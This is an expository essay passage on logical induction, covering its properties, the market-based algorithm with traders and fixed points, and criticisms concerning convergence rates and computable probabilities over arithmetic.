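For every computable f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. But if PA proves no falsehoods, it can neither prove nor refute "PA is consistent", so the price of that sentence settles strictly between $0 and $1. The logical induction criterion does not determine where it settles, since we can build one logical inductor over PA that prices the sentence at 1 cent in the limit and another that prices it at 99 cents.

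Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's probability for a true law should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more and more of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues call this Gaifman inductivity, and no logical inductor over PA has it, since some true laws are unprovable. In return, logical inductors are easy to condition on new assumptions. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by that of B, which is undefined if B has probability 0. Because a logical inductor never rules out a sentence that Γ leaves open, we can condition it on "PA is consistent", or on its negation, and the result is a logical inductor for the enlarged theory.

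Someone who cares more about laws might give up Non-Dogmatism to get Gaifman inductivity. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that this has a serious drawback. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), a computable method that becomes certain of true laws, and has some plausible coherence properties, must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true sentences that are more complex than laws. These sentences have the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where a computer can check the rest. "Program q halts on every input" has this form.

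Some true claims that a program halts on every input have a limiting probability below 1 per cent. To see why, first suppose that a program q runs forever on some input a. Then "q is still running on a after x steps, for every x" is a true law, so its probability tends to 1. It contradicts the claim that q halts on every input, so the probability of that claim tends to 0. Now suppose that every true claim of this kind had a limiting probability of at least 1 per cent. A program could then judge whether q halts on every input by checking whether the claim's current probability is above or below half a per cent. Its answer might change finitely many times, but it would eventually be right and stay right. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for every q, so the second supposition is false. The same argument works for any other positive threshold.

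The problem therefore extends beyond logical inductors. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine a related conflict between computability and the Gaifman condition, which requires a law's probability to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances all hold.

### Seventeen desiderata

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers have wanted from reasoning under logical uncertainty. Logical induction fares as follows:

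| Result | Properties |
|---|---|
| Met | Computability; coherence in the limit; approximate coherence before it; learning statistical patterns; calibration; non-dogmatism about sentences; non-dogmatism about whole theories; matching Solomonoff's predictor, given enough time; usable conditional probabilities; knowledge of its own beliefs; trust in its future beliefs; resistance to Dutch books in practice |
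| Incompatible with those above | Gaifman inductivity |
| Not met | Efficiency; directing effort at the questions that matter for a decision |
| Unclear | Sensible answers about impossible suppositions; use of old evidence |

"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed for only two of the twelve properties it meets, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and the other ten follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something about good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports the laws of probability by deriving them all from one requirement. The paper also concedes that people can disagree about properties that hold only in the long run.

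Non-dogmatism about whole theories is hard to achieve because a theory such as PA has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner who gave each axiom an independent probability of 50 per cent would give probability 0 to all of them being true. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, notes that Solomonoff's predictor has this problem if we feed it the truth values of sentences as bits, so it cannot be conditioned on PA. A logical inductor gives positive probability to all the axioms being true.

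Among the failures, the inability to direct effort matters most to mathematicians. There is no obvious way to tell a logical inductor to think about Goldbach's conjecture. In the discussion under Yuan's post, David Corfield objected that mathematicians' reasons for having a degree of belief in a conjecture are one of the most interesting parts of the subject, and often depend on analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that logical inductors do pick up some analogies. If two efficiently computable sequences of sentences are hard to decide but usually agree, their prices come to track each other, except where there is a better way to predict the differences. Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use can be written as matching lists of sentences, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added that if mathematicians have a repeatable procedure for making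 good guesses, then presumably a fast trader could use it too, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate. I think this is right, but it applies to a long run of guesses and not to any one conjecture.

Before Fermat's Last Theorem was proved in 1994, a mathematician might have said that if it were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Now that we have a proof, we know that the theorem's negation implies every statement, including 1 = 2. Before the proof appears, a logical inductor may well give sensible probabilities conditional on the theorem being false, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that it will.

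The problem of old evidence is that facts known long ago can support a new theory, although a perfect Bayesian would already have taken them into account. In Corfield's mathematical example, you are 50 per cent sure of your formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. You already knew the ring's area, but not that your formula agreed with it. If you had put the chance of the formula being wrong and still passing this test at 10 per cent, your confidence should rise to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. Logical inductors can reuse old data in this way as they discover new patterns. But they discover patterns by running through every fast method, so we learn little from them about how people invent theories.

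### Why MIRI wanted the theory, and a use for it

Soares, a coauthor of the paper, expects any artificial general intelligence to face problems where it must manage uncertainty without being able to work out all the consequences of what it knows. He doubts that people can make such a system's reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it. MIRI studied sentences of logic because mathematicians already have good tools for them, not because it expected advanced AI to be based on logic. A reviewer of an earlier MIRI paper complained that algorithms that enumerate all proofs take exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideal theories of induction were uncomputable, so even an extremely slow algorithm counted as progress.

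In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians published in September, Levine (2026) brings in logical induction where one program has to predict another. His setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played by two programs that can read each other's code. Each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One such program, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it.

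Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by a theorem of Martin Löb. The theorem states that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. PA can prove this, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ.

FairBot relies only on whether it finds a proof. Levine points out that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need a degree of confidence before any proof is available, and he suggests that the day-n price of "the opponent cooperates" could supply it. But for a single opponent, the logical induction criterion doesn't constrain that price on any given day. Provability induction would help with a long series of opponents, if a program could write out their code quickly and each of them provably cooperates. The day-n price of "the nth opponent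 cooperates" would then approach $1 as n grows, even if proving each statement took far longer than n days.

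## Criticisms and replies, 2016 to 2026

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. Most objections to the theory concern this algorithm or the weakness of the criterion it satisfies.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm simulates the traders it has to defeat. No general procedure can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. On day n it runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows, and if the program hasn't produced a valid set of orders by then, that trader does nothing. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others. Trader k starts on day k, so the algorithm simulates only n traders on day n.

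The algorithm then caps each trader's losses. It gives a copy of the trader a budget of $b and scales back any trade that could leave the copy more than $b down in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has bounded possible losses, so a large enough budget never restricts it. The algorithm can't tell from a trader's code how large that budget must be, so it runs a copy for every whole number b.

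All the copies go into one pool, where the orders of trader k with budget b are divided by 2^(k+b). For trader 3 with a $4 budget, for example, they are divided by 128. The budgets, scaled down in the same way, add up to $2, so the pool's net loss can never exceed $2. If any copy's gains grow without limit, the pool's do too, because it receives a fixed fraction of them. A market that the pool cannot exploit is therefore a logical inductor.

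The remaining step is to find such a market. Suppose the pool trades only one sentence today, and at a price of p dollars it buys 3 − 5p shares (a negative number means it sells). It doesn't trade at 60 cents, so 60 cents is a safe price. If it buys 2 − p shares instead, it buys at every price up to $1, and the safe price is $1 because no share bought at that price can make a profit.

With many sentences, the order for one can depend on the prices of the others, so the algorithm has to find safe prices for all of them at once. One rule raises each price by the number of shares the pool would buy, or lowers it by the number the pool would sell, stopping at $1 and $0. The rule is continuous because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it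 cannot gain in any world.

A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm approximates it. It tries lists of fractions until it finds one that limits the pool's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. These limits add up to $1 over all days, so the pool never exploits the market.

This search would take far too long in practice. If the day's orders involve 100 sentences, there are about 10^200 ways to price them in whole cents, and up to 2^100 worlds in which to check each one. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time, which they call underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. They expect a trade-off between the time an inductor spends on each day and the number of days its prices take to settle, but leave measuring that trade-off as an open problem.

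### Why there is no schedule

Someone who ran a logical inductor would want to know when to stop and trust the prices. No program can give a general answer.

Suppose a program could take any sentence and return a day from which the sentence's price stays within 25 cents of its limit. We could run the inductor to that day and mark the sentence "yes" if its price is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise. Theorems have a limit of $1, so they would all get a yes, and refutable sentences would all get a no.

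No program can sort all sentences so that it accepts every theorem of PA and rejects every sentence PA refutes. If one could, we could use a standard construction that lets a program refer to its own code to write a program d that runs the sorter on the sentence "d outputs 0", then outputs 1 if the sorter accepts the sentence and 0 if it rejects it. If the sorter accepts the sentence, d outputs 1, so PA refutes a sentence the sorter accepted. If the sorter rejects it, d outputs 0, so PA proves a sentence the sorter rejected.

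Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result about theorems alone. No computable function can give, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. If such a function existed, we could decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible. We would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the one the function gives on which the price is below $1 by more than that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. Otherwise there is no proof to find, but Non-Dogmatism keeps the limiting price below $1, so the search for a low price eventually succeeds.

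These arguments are about how the price of an arbitrary sentence changes as the days pass. Provability induction is instead about the number N after which the nth sentence on a list always costs nearly $1 on day n. For a particular list and margin, N is a fixed number, and someone might be able to prove a bound on it, although "Logical Induction" gives none. But no program can supply a correct N for every list of theorems. If such a program always returned some number, we could use it as f by giving it a list that repeats a single sentence.

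Critics conclude that these results are less encouraging than most asymptotic ones. A slow polynomial-time algorithm gives some hope that a faster one will follow, but no improvement to a logical inductor will ever let us know when its prices have become accurate. Convergence alone is also a weak requirement. Newton's method and testing every fraction in turn can both converge to a root of an equation, but Newton's method is usually much faster.

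The usual reply is that much of learning theory is asymptotic too. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two Bayesians who agree about which events have probability zero will eventually make nearly the same predictions, but their theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. Some delay is also unavoidable, because nobody can use the first million observations to tell apart two hypotheses that agree about them. On this view the algorithm is an existence proof, and convergence rates can be left to later papers. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it gives no reason to trust the probability the algorithm assigns to a particular sentence on a particular day.

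### Counting mistakes instead of days

The construction gives one kind of finite guarantee that Garrabrant and colleagues do not state but that follows from their proof. The pool never gains more than $1, and the members other than trader k never lose more than $2 in total, so trader k with a budget of $b can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

The trader behind provability induction buys shares in theorems for less than 90 cents each and waits for the proofs. It never risks as much as $1, so a budget of $1 is enough. If it is tenth on the list of traders, its total gains stay below $6,144. Since it makes more than 10 cents on every share, it can buy at most about 61,000 shares, however long the market runs.

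Learning theorists call this a mistake bound, which limits how many errors a predictor makes but not when it makes them. Here the bound leaves out errors made while the trader waits for a proof, because the trader buys nothing during that time.

The bound also doubles with every place on the list. If the list runs from short programs to long ones, a 100-bit program might be around place 2^100, which makes its bound about 2^(2^100). The proof would work just as well if a trader's weight depended on the length of its program instead, and the bound for a 100-bit program would then be closer to 2^100. Defenders of the theory favour this kind of weighting because they think simple patterns are more likely to matter. Critics agree that a good ordering might lead to useful algorithms, but argue that the ordering would then explain their success, since the logical induction criterion allows any ordering,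 including one that puts a million useless programs first.

### One pattern at a time

Each list of theorems has its own N, and no single N works for every list. On any given day, the algorithm gives a nonzero price only to the finitely many sentences that the pool might trade, so on day 1,000,000 infinitely many theorems have a price of $0. A list can have one of these theorems as entry 1,000,000 and "1+1=2" as every other entry. A program can write out this list quickly, so provability induction applies to it, yet the price of entry 1,000,000 on day 1,000,000 is $0. The same construction works for any other day.

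Critics regard the lack of a time bound as the theory's main weakness. The criterion guarantees that the market will eventually defeat each trader, but there is no date by which it has defeated all of them, or even most of the ones we care about. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after number 10^100, its prices for the first 10^100 days would be the same, but the proof that it is a logical inductor would fail. As with the finite changes to prices discussed earlier, the criterion depends on differences that nobody could ever observe.

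The shortened algorithm keeps some of the guarantees. Provability induction needs only one trader for each list and margin. If that trader is among the first 10^100, the prices on that list still come within that margin of $1.

A guarantee covering all traders would also be too strong, because a trader can have hard facts built into it. Suppose three distant digits of pi look random, so that a share paying $1 if they have a particular value costs about a tenth of a cent. A trader with the right value built in can multiply its money about a thousandfold. There will always be facts like this that market prices do not yet reflect, and some trader contains each one.

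A single trader can enforce many patterns if a quick program can organise them, so one guarantee can cover many lists together, though not all lists. Suppose a program can quickly write out, on each day n, the nth sentence from each of the first n lists in some family, and all of these sentences are theorems. One trader can watch all n sentences and spread its purchases over whichever are cheap, holding at most one unsettled share in total. Every share eventually pays $1, so this trader would exploit any market in which at least one of the day's n sentences kept turning out to be cheap. For large n, all n sentences must therefore cost nearly $1 on day n. The same approach works for a growing collection of statistical patterns or coherence rules. These guarantees still give no date by which the prices must meet them.

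### Prices that never change

Another objection is that the beliefs the criterion leads to do not satisfy it. Suppose we use the limiting probabilities P_∞ as the prices on every day. They are not computable, so they cannot be a market, but a trader can exploit them even if we waive that requirement.

To see how, suppose the language has a constant, c, for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. The sentences "c = 1", "c = 2", "c = 3" and so on exclude one another, so their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1 and must tend to 0. On day n, a trader spends $1 on shares of "c = n". Prices never change, so the next day it sells them for $1 and spends that on shares of "c = n+1". It never risks more than $1. When "c = n" costs a tenth of a cent, it holds 1,000 shares, which are worth $1,000 in a plausible world where c is n. This value rises without limit as n grows. (PA has lists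 of unsettled sentences that would serve the same purpose.) The strategy fails against a real logical inductor because the trader cannot count on getting its dollar back.

This seems odd if we think of P_∞ as a state of maximal knowledge that the prices approach. One answer is that a logical inductor's current prices do agree with its estimates of its later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for an efficiently computable list of sentences, the difference between the price of the nth sentence on day n and the inductor's estimate that day of its price on a chosen later day tends to 0 as n grows.

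Another reply is that the criterion should be stricter in a different way, by requiring success on every deductive process. The original definition considers one process at a time, so prices tailored to that process could satisfy it through foreknowledge rather than learning. The algorithm already meets the stricter requirement, since it works for any deductive process it is given. Constant prices cannot meet it, because one process might announce that c = 7 and another that c = 8, and no fixed price for "c = 7" is right for both.

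A weaker version of the criterion permits constant prices. According to an unpublished result, a method that meets the weaker version for every deductive process also meets the original for every process, though the proof may need further technical assumptions. If this is right, permitting constant prices makes little difference to which general methods count as logical inductors.

A related limitation for forecasting is that the definition requires the deductive process to be computable, which excludes observations of random events. One proposed repair lets each trader's rule for day n take as input the sentences published by day n−1.

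### Would a prior over programs do as well?

Some readers doubt that the market machinery is needed. They argue that Solomonoff's predictor already combines all programs, so if we gave it the truth values of sentences, it would find any shortcut for predicting which sentences are provable, including the rule that everything on a certain list is true.

The known theorems prove less than that. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict bits that follow a computable rule, even if the bits around them have no pattern. But a rule can also relate bits to one another. Suppose bit 1,000 always equals bit 2,000, and neither is predictable in advance. A good reasoner gives them the same probability before seeing either. The 2011 theorem implies only that the method will learn to predict the later bit once it has seen the earlier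 one. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and does not cover patterns that are partly random.

Logical inductors do learn provable relations between undecided sentences, by Affine Provability Induction.

Running time is the other difficulty. Solomonoff's algorithm is uncomputable, while Garrabrant's is computable. Xu uses this contrast in *An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction* to explain why logical induction is also called Garrabrant induction. The obvious way to make a mixture of programs computable is to limit their running time, but Garrabrant's 2015 predictor did this and ended up rewarding programs for agreeing with their own earlier guesses. Other time-limited mixtures might avoid this problem, but nobody in this debate has produced one with a proof that it learns relations between sentences as logical inductors do.

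### Computable probabilities over arithmetic

The most recent criticism comes from philosophy and is not aimed at logical induction. Mercier and colleagues take up a project of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He wanted a system of inductive logic with a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, which requires at least arithmetic, and with probabilities that are accessible, ideally computable.

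They prove that no computable function can assign probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic if it gives every theorem of PA probability 1 and adds up correctly over sentences that PA proves incompatible. If such a function existed, a program could go through the sentences in order and choose each one or its negation, so that the sentences chosen so far always have a positive probability of all being true. At least one choice always qualifies, and the program could find one by calculating the probabilities more and more accurately. The program would then list a consistent theory that includes PA and settles every sentence of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

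There are probabilities that a program can compute in the limit, and Mercier and colleagues build some by going through the sentences of arithmetic and adding each one to PA unless the theory so far refutes it. This produces a complete theory, which gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and mixing several such theories gives probabilities in between. But a program can only produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. We never know how close the current guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. Sensible scientists rely on asymptotic statistical methods only when the rate of convergence is reasonable. Mercier and colleagues find limit-computable probabilities "wholly unsatisfying" because they lack a comparable guarantee.

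They do not discuss logical induction, but their theorem has implications for it. P_∞ is coherent and certain of every theorem of PA, so it cannot be computable. It is computable in the limit, because the computable daily prices converge to it. It therefore belongs to the class of probabilities they find unsatisfying.

The prices on any single day are computable, so they must break one of the rules. The algorithm's prices do so drastically, since every day infinitely many theorems have a price of zero. Provability induction constrains these daily prices in a way that computability in the limit alone would not, because it requires them to be nearly right, from some day on, along every efficiently computable list of theorems. But it doesn't specify that day, so it won't satisfy someone who insists on a known rate of convergence either.

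Mercier and colleagues hope for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing all of it in advance. They suggest using worlds that may be inconsistent, or requiring only that someone who has learned both A and "A implies B" can conclude B. Logical induction already has both features in some form. Its plausible worlds can contradict arithmetic, and once the deductive process has published A and "A implies B", the price of B tends to $1.
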